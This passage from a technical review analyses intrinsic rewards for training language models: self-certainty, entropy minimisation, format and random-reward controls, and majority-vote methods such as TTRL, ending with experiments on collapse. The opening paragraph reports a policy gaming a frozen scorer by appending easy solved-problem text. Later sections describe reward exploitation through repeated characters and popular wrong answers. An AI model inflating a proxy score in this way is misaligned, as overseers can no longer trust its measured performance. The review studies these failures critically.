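In the run where the policy appended a solved problem to its answers, the scorer was a frozen copy of the model from before training. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so a long stretch of easy text raises the whole answer's score, just as the 90 easy tokens did for sequence probability. The frozen copy kept giving this text high scores, and the policy learned to produce more of it.

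Training remained stable when the current policy supplied the scores instead. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation. As further evidence, they compared the self-certainty of correct and incorrect answers on MATH500. Intuitor's model was more confident overall than the untrained one, but its self-certainty separated correct from incorrect answers more clearly than the answer-key model's did.

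How the score is used in training also matters. When the group adjusted the weights directly to raise self-certainty, without sampled rollouts and advantages, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. GRPO can only make some of the model's own answers more likely than others, while direct optimization can change the probabilities in any way that raises the score.

A moving scorer isn't a reliable safeguard, however. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 3B model on the same problems, also with scores from the current policy and the same KL penalty. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in 20 updates, then fell to 49.6% by update 60. One possible reason for the difference is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The Intuitor runs lowered the learning rate towards the end, so the last updates could do little harm. When the Intuitor group trained the 7B model with a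 learning rate three times higher, performance rose briefly and then declined.

### Rewarding low entropy

Agarwal and colleagues tested entropy minimization on a larger scale, with 35,000 mathematics and 25,000 programming prompts. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics, and a separate 7B model for code. Their reinforcement learning method samples four rollouts per prompt and rewards either low token entropy or high sequence probability. On most benchmarks it performed about as well as GRPO with labelled answers, and on three it did better. They used validation results to decide when to stop each run, so the method relied partly on an external signal to avoid a late decline.

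They also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting the probabilities at each step as the model wrote. This let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The weights didn't change, so the model can't have learned anything, and some of the gain from lower entropy must come from making fewer unlikely choices while writing. This can't explain the Intuitor results, because those tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

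The same study found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, improved less in mathematics than the Qwen models. It also found that lowering entropy did not improve performance on a task about the values of individual people. The researchers point out that confidence is a poor guide to quality on that task.

Prabhudesai and colleagues call their entropy reward RENT. Except on GSM8K, they trained each model on the same benchmark questions they later tested it on, without giving it the answers. They found that accuracy correlated most with confidence in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, and only weakly with confidence in the early tokens. This is a concern for planners because an impossible first action can ruin a plan even when the model is confident about the final steps.

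When Zhao and colleagues tried an entropy reward on the 1.5B model in their own set-up, the model began producing the same character in response to every prompt after a few updates. They had predicted this failure because repetitive text has low entropy. Once a word has appeared twenty times in a row, the model predicts it again with near certainty, and the 1.5B model was already prone to repetition. On the 3B model, the entropy reward reached about the same peak as self-certainty, but performance then declined steadily over two passes through the data while the answers grew longer.

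Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking on newer models. With a token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH500 in 80 updates, while with self-certainty it fell to 52.2%. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, the token-entropy run had collapsed by update 40 and the self-certainty run had not, so neither reward is better for every model.

The token-entropy run that produced Qwen3-4B's large rise on MATH500 eventually lowered its score on AIME 2025, a harder competition. The AIME score rose at first from 50.0%, then fell to 30.8%. Answers could be up to 20,480 tokens long on AIME but only 3,072 on MATH500. A model that learned to reason more briefly would gain on MATH500, where it had been running out of tokens, and could lose on AIME, where it had not. AIME has few questions and its scores are noisy, but the pattern suggests that Qwen3-4B gained on MATH500 partly because more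 of its answers finished within the limit.

### Learning to answer at all

The smallest Intuitor model gives the clearest sign that these scores measure more than reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.002 to 0.711 on GSM8K, but it is unlikely to have learned grade-school arithmetic in 58 updates without being shown a correct answer. The test used a chat format, which the untrained model answered with repetitive nonsense. On MMLU-Pro, where Zhao and colleagues kept the benchmark's original prompt, its score rose only from 0.297 to 0.310.

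Larger models show signs of the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B started at 0.553 on GSM8K, below the 3B model's 0.673. Qwen3-14B started at 0.480 on GSM8K but at 0.794 on MATH500, although the MATH500 problems are much harder. A model that can solve competition problems can do grade-school arithmetic, so it must have lost points on GSM8K for reasons other than weak mathematics. After Intuitor training, it scored 0.864 on GSM8K, while its MATH500 score rose by only four points.

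Zhang and colleagues measured the effect directly by sorting Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 answers according to whether they were correct and whether the final result was in a box, as required.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The study gives the last total as 235, but its counts add up to 261. After 20 updates, the model found two fewer right answers than before, but it had learned to put more of them in the required box. Its score therefore rose by 28 problems on the usual measure, which counts only answers in the right format.

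The printed transcripts show how this happens. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct value of a product of sines, 9/256, then started checking it "with another approach" and continued until it ran out of tokens. After 40 updates with an entropy reward, it solved the problem neatly and stopped. After 80, it worked through a different problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 and got −5 instead of −13. It gave the wrong answer without checking. The researchers call the first behaviour underconfidence and the last overconfidence.

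They also counted 14 transition words, such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. Their share of the text fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.7% to 0.3% in Qwen2.5-3B. Models tend to have high entropy at these words, so a confidence reward discourages them. It is less certain that losing them causes the later errors, because in Qwen3-4B their share settled at about 4.4% by update 20, while accuracy on MATH500 kept falling until update 60.

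These figures may understate how much the loss matters for a planner. The word "wait" often comes just before a model corrects a step that fails because the hand still holds a block or the van hasn't loaded the parcel. Training that removes the word may also remove these corrections.

Instruction-tuned models have less of this formatting gain left to make. The instruction-tuned 3B model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, got worse when trained with self-certainty, falling from 63.6% to 49.6% on MATH500 and from 86.0% to 74.5% on GSM8K. To find out where the benefit disappears, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions and trained each blend. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved considerably, while those at 0.436 or below improved little or not at all. They conclude that confidence rewards help models that start out uncertain.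 But the blends also differ in other ways, including how well they follow the answer format, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of entropy.

### How much a format reward explains

Prabhudesai and colleagues included a control for formatting. They trained models with a reward of 1 for using the required answer format and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer was correct. They also tried a random reward of 0 or 1. The results below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

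| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

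The format reward accounts for about a third of RENT's average gain. The random reward produced almost the same scores as the format reward, which suggests that it too mostly taught formatting. The choice of questions matters in explaining the remaining two thirds of the gain. The largest improvement was on AIME, and the model had trained on the same 30 questions it was tested on. It never saw the correct answers, but it had many chances to settle on an answer to each question.

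GSM8K is the exception, with separate questions for training and testing. Of the six models Prabhudesai and colleagues tested on it, five scored within about one point of the format reward when trained with RENT, some higher and some lower. Most of these five had little room to improve. The sixth, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 38.1% before training, 39.3% with the format reward and 49.2% with RENT. This is the study's best evidence that a confidence reward can teach something beyond formatting that carries over to new questions, but it comes from a single model.

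These results also contrast with the decline of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, since all six models were instruction-tuned and nearly all their scores rose. The two studies used different models and mostly different training questions, and neither tested which difference caused the opposite results.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, 13.8 with a format reward and 24.1 with a reward for agreeing with incorrect answers. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. If a Qwen model improves this much with a random reward, a similar improvement with a confidence reward is weak evidence that confidence identifies good reasoning.

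The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to a bias in GRPO that amplifies whatever the model already strongly prefers. Without a bias, the updates should cancel out, since every rollout has the same chance of a good score. The clipping rule can create such a bias. With a limit of 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.02 to beyond 0.024. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, so clipping never stops its rise, although it does limit its fall, at 0.72. On balance, random rewards make likely tokens likelier. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes clipped training under random rewards as mainly a change in entropy. If this account is right, a random reward under GRPO acts as a weak, unintended confidence reward.

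What it amplifies depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math models often write solutions in the style of Python code without running any, and their answers tend to be better when they do. Training with random rewards makes them do this more often. According to *Spurious Rewards*, Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models do not improve in the same way.

Another possible explanation is memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning that the model's pretraining text already contained the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the change to particular layers in Qwen2.5 and argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. To test the mechanism, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model that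 had learned to reason better or to format its answers would also get such questions right, so this criterion assumes part of what is in dispute.

A low starting score can also inflate a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many studies measure improvement from a poorly prompted model. They argue that training should at least beat the easy alternative of showing the untrained model a few solved examples. *Spurious Rewards*, in which the chip company Graphcore's research group summarizes the paper, roughly estimates the effect by subtracting about 15 points from each gain. That leaves around 15 points for true answers, 10 for incorrect ones, 5 for random rewards and none for the format reward.

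Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, discusses an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained only to raise its entropy, the reverse of what RENT does, and improved by 27.4% on MATH500. Agarwal and colleagues note that such training eventually collapses, while theirs did not. Still, if both raising and lowering confidence can improve a Qwen2.5-Math model's score on this benchmark, a higher score provides little evidence about why rewarding confidence works.

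### Other models and cleaner data

Results from outside the Qwen family are therefore stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with Intuitor, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% when trained with the answer key. An instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, almost the same as with the key. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the random-reward study, reports in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that spurious rewards brought no comparable gains on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or OLMo 2 7B. So rewarding confidence evidently helped these models in a way that random rewards do not. OLMo's developers have also published its training data, so others can check it for test problems. However, the improvement was narrow, as OLMo gained only two points on GSM8K and lost two on CRUXEval.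 The experiment also had no format control.

The Intuitor group also trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B with random rewards, which severely damaged the model. Intuitor's results on the same model are therefore unlikely to come from GRPO's bias alone, though they could still come largely from formatting.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses the worry about contamination in another way. The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text with test problems removed, then minimized entropy on a single unlabelled problem for about ten updates. They report substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming. Memorized test answers can't explain these gains, but one problem and ten updates can't teach a model much mathematics either, so the training probably brought out abilities or habits the model already had.

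Intuitor also works on larger models, up to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH500, slightly more than it did when trained with the answer key. The original settings had failed on larger models. Even before training, the 7B model would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and the reward made it do this more. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more rollouts per problem.

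Their one complete failure was the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which started near zero on MATH and stayed there. They suspect that it couldn't handle the chat format. The 1.5B Qwen model started almost as low but recovered, presumably because a few of its rollouts were coherent and scored higher than the rest. A confidence reward can only reinforce answers a model already produces, so it doesn't help if none of them is usable.

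## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers: test-time reinforcement learning

An agreement reward scores a rollout by whether its final answer matches those of other rollouts for the same problem, so it needs several rollouts, whereas a confidence score needs only one. The idea comes from self-consistency, a 2022 technique in which a model answers a question several times and returns the most common answer. This often raises accuracy without any training. Rewarding agreement with the most common answer trains the model to give that answer on its first attempt.

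### When agreement indicates correctness

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Rollouts with different mistakes end at different answers, so the correct answer, which all the error-free rollouts share, can be the most common even when most rollouts are wrong. Papers usually call choosing the most common answer a majority vote, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it is a plurality rule, since the winner doesn't need more than half the votes.

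*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest case, a question with two possible answers. If the model answers correctly with probability ρ and produces m rollouts, the probability that the majority vote differs from the model's more likely answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). With ρ = 0.7 and 64 rollouts, this bound is about 0.6%. With ρ = 0.3 and the same number of rollouts, the wrong answer is more likely, and the bound implies that the vote picks it at least 99.4% of the time. More rollouts make the vote more stable, but they can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes.

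Many rollouts share such mistakes because the same weights produce every rollout. Suppose a van drives to a shop at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 48 km/h, since it spends longer at the lower speed, but people often answer 50. If a model picked up this misconception from its training text, its rollouts may agree on 50 as strongly as they agree on correct answers to other questions.

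### From a vote to an update

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced Test-Time Reinforcement Learning. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the problems it is about to be tested on, without their answers. Each update has five steps:

1. The model writes 64 rollouts for a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each one.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct.
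4. Of the 64 rollouts, 32 go into training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. GRPO updates the model, and the new model votes afresh the next time the problem comes up.

The table applies this to two invented groups of eight rollouts for the van problem. For simplicity, all eight both vote and train.

| Rollout | First group: answer | Advantage from vote | Second group: answer | Advantage from vote | Advantage from answer key |
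|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 48 | +0.77 | 50 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 6–7 | 50 | −1.29 | 48 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 8 | 20 | −1.29 | 100 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

In the first group, the vote gives the same advantages as an answer key. In the second, it reinforces the five rollouts that share the misconception and discourages the two correct ones, so the next group will probably contain more 50s. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the votes each round.

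### What TTRL achieved

Zuo's group trained each model separately on each benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
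| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on GPQA are much smaller. One likely reason is that GPQA is multiple-choice, so wrong answers are more likely to match each other. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose almost as fast as it did when the researchers trained it on the test answers themselves. Training on one benchmark also improved the model's scores on the others, so it had not just memorized answers.

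These results are surprising because the votes were often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the pseudo-labels of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right for only 37% of the problems. Zuo and colleagues explain the improvement partly by a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the eight answers to the van problem are 50, 50, 48, 20, 24, 96, 100 and 120. The vote picks 50 instead of the correct answer, 48, but the last five answers are also wrong and correctly get 0, so five of the eight rewards are right. On AIME 2024, where the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's predictions, 92% of the initial rewards were right.

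That figure makes the reward look better than it is. If every rollout scored 0, a model with 12.9% accuracy would get the right reward about 87% of the time but learn nothing. In the example with scattered answers, GRPO gives both 50s an advantage of +1.73 and every other answer, including the 48, −0.58, so the update still favours the wrong answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak.

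A more convincing explanation is that a wrong vote lowers accuracy only slightly on a problem the model rarely solves. Suppose 40% of rollouts are correct on one problem, where the wrong answers vary, and 10% are correct on another, where most rollouts give the same wrong answer. Average accuracy is 25%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it will solve the first problem every time and the second never, and the average will rise to 50%. This is called sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely.

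### How a model can beat its own vote

Zuo's group found that training raised accuracy above that of the model's original vote, where sharpening alone would stop. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its initial 16-answer vote. The 7B version also beat its initial 64-answer vote on every benchmark they tested.

This is possible because the pseudo-labels change as the model does. Suppose that on the van problem, 50 initially gets five votes and 48 gets two. The reward on that problem favours 50, but training on other speed problems, where the most common answer is correct, may teach the model a method that also works here. If this makes 48 the most common answer, the reward starts to reinforce 48 instead.

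Wang and colleagues found evidence of such transfer when they followed individual MATH-500 problems during vote-based training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct learned to solve nearly all the problems that its initial vote had got right, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct learned to solve about 90% of them. Llama's failures on the rest show that training can lose solutions available at the start. Both models also solved some problems that their initial votes had got wrong.

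Part of the improvement probably came simply from the model learning to finish its answers, as with confidence rewards, which also makes its votes more useful. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training on these problems raised accuracy to 71.2% and cut the average length to 624 tokens.

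The instruction-tuned version of the same model had less to learn about finishing its answers. In tests by Wang's group, TTRL raised its MATH-500 score from 73.2% to 77.9%, a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 40.3 for the base model. The larger Qwen gains call for the same caution as those from confidence rewards, since random rewards can also produce large gains. The results for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct are more persuasive. Its score rose from 43.9% to 61.6% in the original study and from 40.3% to 57.4% in the rerun.

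The rerun covered five instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks and reported each run's final score rather than its best score during training. TTRL finished above the starting score in 23 of the 30 model-benchmark pairs and below it in four, and training collapsed in the other three. In the worst completed run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro.

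Wang and colleagues also report a failure on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could solve almost none of the problems, so almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong. During training, the share of rollouts that agreed with the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

### Voting on separate training problems

In TTRL's main experiments, the model trains on the same problems it is tested on. Zhao and colleagues tested voting in the more ordinary setting, where training and test problems are separate, by repeating their Intuitor experiment on Qwen2.5-3B with a vote as the reward.

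| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.093 | 0.236 |
| Answer key | 0.826 | 0.636 | 0.085 | 0.341 |
| Vote | 0.820 | 0.636 | 0.086 | 0.299 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.416 |

In mathematics, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the answer key and better than training on self-certainty. It lacked Intuitor's advantage in programming, perhaps because a vote, like an answer key, depends only on the final answer. The comparison used only one model, which could already solve about half of the MATH500 problems, so its votes on similar training problems were probably right much of the time.

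### Clusters of meaning

TTRL gives the same reward to every answer except the most common one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this discards information, since the correct answer may be among the less frequent ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, propose a graded reward called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). It clusters answers by meaning and rewards each rollout with the fraction of the group's rollouts that fall in its cluster.

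In the first van group, the rewards would be 5/8 for an answer of 48, 2/8 for 50 and 1/8 for 20. The advantages become +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, so the second most common answer is penalized less than the rarest. This gives a correct minority answer some protection when the majority is wrong, but training still pushes the model away from that answer. EMPO also skips questions on which the answers are too scattered or already nearly unanimous.

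Text-matching rules sort mathematical answers into clusters. For questions with answers in words, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters decides whether two final answers imply each other. This model brings in information from outside the policy, so the reward isn't purely intrinsic by the definition used here.

Unlike TTRL, EMPO kept the training questions separate from the tests. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with an answer key. Training on questions with answers in words raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%. But before this training, the model already reached 46.8% when the prompt included five solved examples, so most of that gain was possible without training.

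The same study counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better than the base model with k at 16 or 32, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base model caught up and sometimes overtook them. This was true of both EMPO and training with an answer key. The researchers conclude that both methods mainly make the model more reliable at choosing good lines of reasoning that it could already produce.

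### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

A model can also get a high agreement reward by answering "0" to every problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, use this example to argue for looking at the reasoning steps. Their method, CoVo, stops a rollout's reasoning at several points and calculates how likely the model would be to give each of the final answers from all the rollouts if it had to answer there.

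CoVo computes two quantities from these probabilities. Consistency is the share of points at which the rollout's own final answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last point at which another answer is the most probable, counting from 0, divided by the number of points. If a rollout ends at 48 and the most probable answers at five points are 50, 50, 48, 48 and 48, its consistency is 3/5, or 0.6. The last disagreement is at point 1, so its volatility is 1/5, or 0.2. If the last disagreement were at point 3, its volatility would be 0.6. Correct rollouts tended to settle on their answer earlier than incorrect ones.

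CoVo averages over rollouts with the same answer, so an answer doesn't get a higher reward just because it is common. It treats each rollout as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility, adds the arrows, and divides the length of the sum by their number. Volatility therefore has no effect when only one rollout gives an answer, or when all the rollouts that give it are equally volatile, because turning every arrow by the same angle doesn't change the length of the sum. In a simpler version, consistency minus volatility, volatility always lowers the reward, but this version is more sensitive to outliers. CoVo also rewards less predictable steps, to keep the rollouts varied. With the full method, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with an answer key.

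*Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the vote but weights it by confidence. Its method, COMPASS, tracks the gap in probability between the two likeliest tokens at each position and gives a heavier vote to rollouts with a steadier gap. In one example from the paper, the correct answer, 204, and a wrong one, 36, had three votes each, and the weights broke the tie by 2.46 to 2.41. But the most confident rollout gave a third answer, which was wrong because the rollout had converted four hours into 360 minutes.

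COMPASS adds a reward for the reasoning path, which is highest when the model makes a clear choice at points of high entropy. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.5% with COMPASS and 20.0% with TTRL, both with a shortened training schedule. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did worse with COMPASS, scoring 3.5% compared with 6.7% with TTRL. Xing and colleagues suggest that when such a weak model is uncertain, it is often just confused, so rewarding decisive choices reinforces the confusion.

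### A model that sets its own problems

R-Zero, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, also removes the need for human-written problems. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers each one several times. If p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the main part of the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|. This part is highest when half the answers match and zero when all of them do. The solver then trains on these problems, treating the most common answer to each as correct.

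This reward steers the challenger away from problems that are too easy for the solver to learn from and towards problems on which the vote is less decisive. As the problems get harder, their pseudo-labels are likely to become less reliable, and no human author ensures that each problem has an answer.

### Why plans are harder to compare

These methods depend on detecting when two rollouts agree, which is easy for numbers but not for plans. Suppose eight blocks lie on a table and the goal is to build four towers of two blocks each. The hand can build the towers in any order, so there are 24 equally short plans. Out of eight rollouts, six might give different correct plans while two give the same faulty plan, which leaves out the last action. A vote on the text then picks the faulty plan, and GRPO gives the two faulty rollouts an advantage of +1.73 each and the six correct ones −0.58 each.

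Comparing the actions without their order would group the six correct plans together, but it would also group them with a plan that stacks a block before picking it up. A better comparison would keep only the necessary ordering, such as picking up a block before stacking it, and ignore which tower comes first. Working out which orderings are necessary requires knowing the preconditions and effects of every action. Even then, a van route and a courier booking that both deliver the parcel would count as different answers.

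Another option is to compare the final states the plans reach. If a simulator runs the plans, it can check the goal directly and no vote is needed. If the model predicts the final states instead, its rollouts will probably agree whether or not the plans work, because the prompt states the goal and every plan is meant to reach it. A model could also judge whether two plans are equivalent, as in EMPO, but it would need much the same understanding of preconditions that GPT-4 lacked when it judged Blocksworld plans.

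Voting is more promising for short questions about a plan, such as what the hand is holding after the fifth action or which action fails first, as long as the prompt doesn't give away the answer. Taking the majority of five verdicts made Gemini more accurate at judging its own Blocksworld plans, whereas choosing the most common of 15 whole plans barely helped GPT-4. Votes on such questions could supply a reward for planning. Zuo and colleagues tested TTRL only on questions with a short final answer, and they leave tasks that involve acting in an environment to future work.

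## Why long training on an intrinsic reward fails: the collapse experiments

Most of the gains described so far came from short runs or small sets of problems. Zhao et al. trained Intuitor for 58 updates, and TTRL adapts a model to one benchmark at a time. When He et al. trained models for longer and on thousands of problems, the reward kept rising but accuracy eventually fell. They also derived a formula for how voting changes the policy, which partly explains this result. The evidence in this section comes from mathematics problems and simpler tasks, and none of the experiments trained a model on plans made of actions.

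### How one update sharpens the policy

The derivation starts from the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. If the reward r stays fixed, a known result gives the policy that maximizes this objective:

new probability of a rollout = reference probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For a majority vote r is 1 or 0, so an exact update multiplies the probability of each rollout with the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and then rescales them all. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

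p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each exact update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). He et al. then use the new policy as the reference for the next update, so the multiplication repeats. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72, and a majority answer that starts at 40% reaches about 93% after three updates.

| Exact updates | Odds of the majority answer | Probability |
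|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 64% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 83% |
| 3 | 13.39 | 93% |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. In the average-speed problem, the majority answer's probability would grow at the same rate from the same starting probability whether that answer was 48, which is correct, or 50, the common mistake. The update also treats all rollouts with the majority answer alike, so one that reached 48 by a faulty argument keeps its share within that group.

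*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) credits Audrey Huang and colleagues with an earlier formal account of the same idea. Their paper, *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describes self-improvement as sharpening towards responses that already have a high probability.

A β of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but real training uses much lower values. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is about 72 billion, and one exact update would raise the 40% answer to almost 100%. Real training moves much more slowly because each gradient step makes only part of that change. He and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their default runs, which corresponds to a β of zero, so the formula describes the direction of their training better than its speed.

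The choice of reference also matters. GRPO usually keeps the reference fixed at the model from before training, so the multiplication happens only once. With β = 1, the 40% answer would stop at 64%. With β = 0.04, it would stop so close to 100% that the difference has no practical effect.

### What the theorem proves

He and colleagues state a theorem that, under repeated updates, the majority answer's probability p converges to 1 and the remaining probability, 1 − p, shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. For exact updates, this is right in the long run. In the table, the remaining probability falls from 60% to 36%, then 17%, then 7%. These are successive factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, which approach e^(−1), or 0.37.

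For real updates, the main text assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. These assumptions don't prove that the probability converges to 1 or that it does so at the stated rate. For example, a probability that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises with every update but never passes 50%.

The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance between the current probability and the one an exact update would give. The probability then does converge to 1. If every update covers exactly the fraction η, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by a factor of 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)) each time. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is about 0.94, which means much slower convergence than the theorem's factor of 0.37, which requires η = 1. One inequality in the proof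 is also slightly too strong, because it applies the final rate of shrinkage to earlier updates, when shrinkage can be slower. The probability still converges to 1, because it never falls below its starting value and the shrinkage therefore can't stall.

The assumptions looked reasonable in a small test. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per update. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts. Their shares rose at each of the first ten updates and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by update 50, and the majority answer to each problem stayed the same throughout.

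The extension to other rewards is less secure, and the paper only sketches a proof. It claims that for most intrinsic rewards, a more probable output always gets a higher score. This isn't true for rewards that average over tokens. In the earlier sequence-probability example, adding 90 easy tokens to a ten-token plan lowered the probability of the whole text from about 0.35 to 0.14 but raised its average score. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis, as the paper acknowledges, because it doesn't depend on which token the model chose.

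A larger gap is that the theorem can't explain why accuracy falls below its starting level in the experiments. If the model settled on its initial majority answer to every problem, its final accuracy would equal that of its initial vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single rollout. The theorem can therefore explain why the reward keeps rising and why accuracy improves at first. For accuracy to fall that far, training on some problems must damage the answers to others.

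### From parity to collapse

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 64 problems, with 8 rollouts per problem. One run rewarded answers that matched the majority answer, and another rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The team tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging results over 32 attempts at each problem.

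Early in training, the vote worked at least as well as the answer key on all three benchmarks. After that, the voting reward continued to rise, but test accuracy and reward accuracy fell. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts for which the vote and the answer key would give the same reward. The policy's entropy dropped faster with the vote than with the key.

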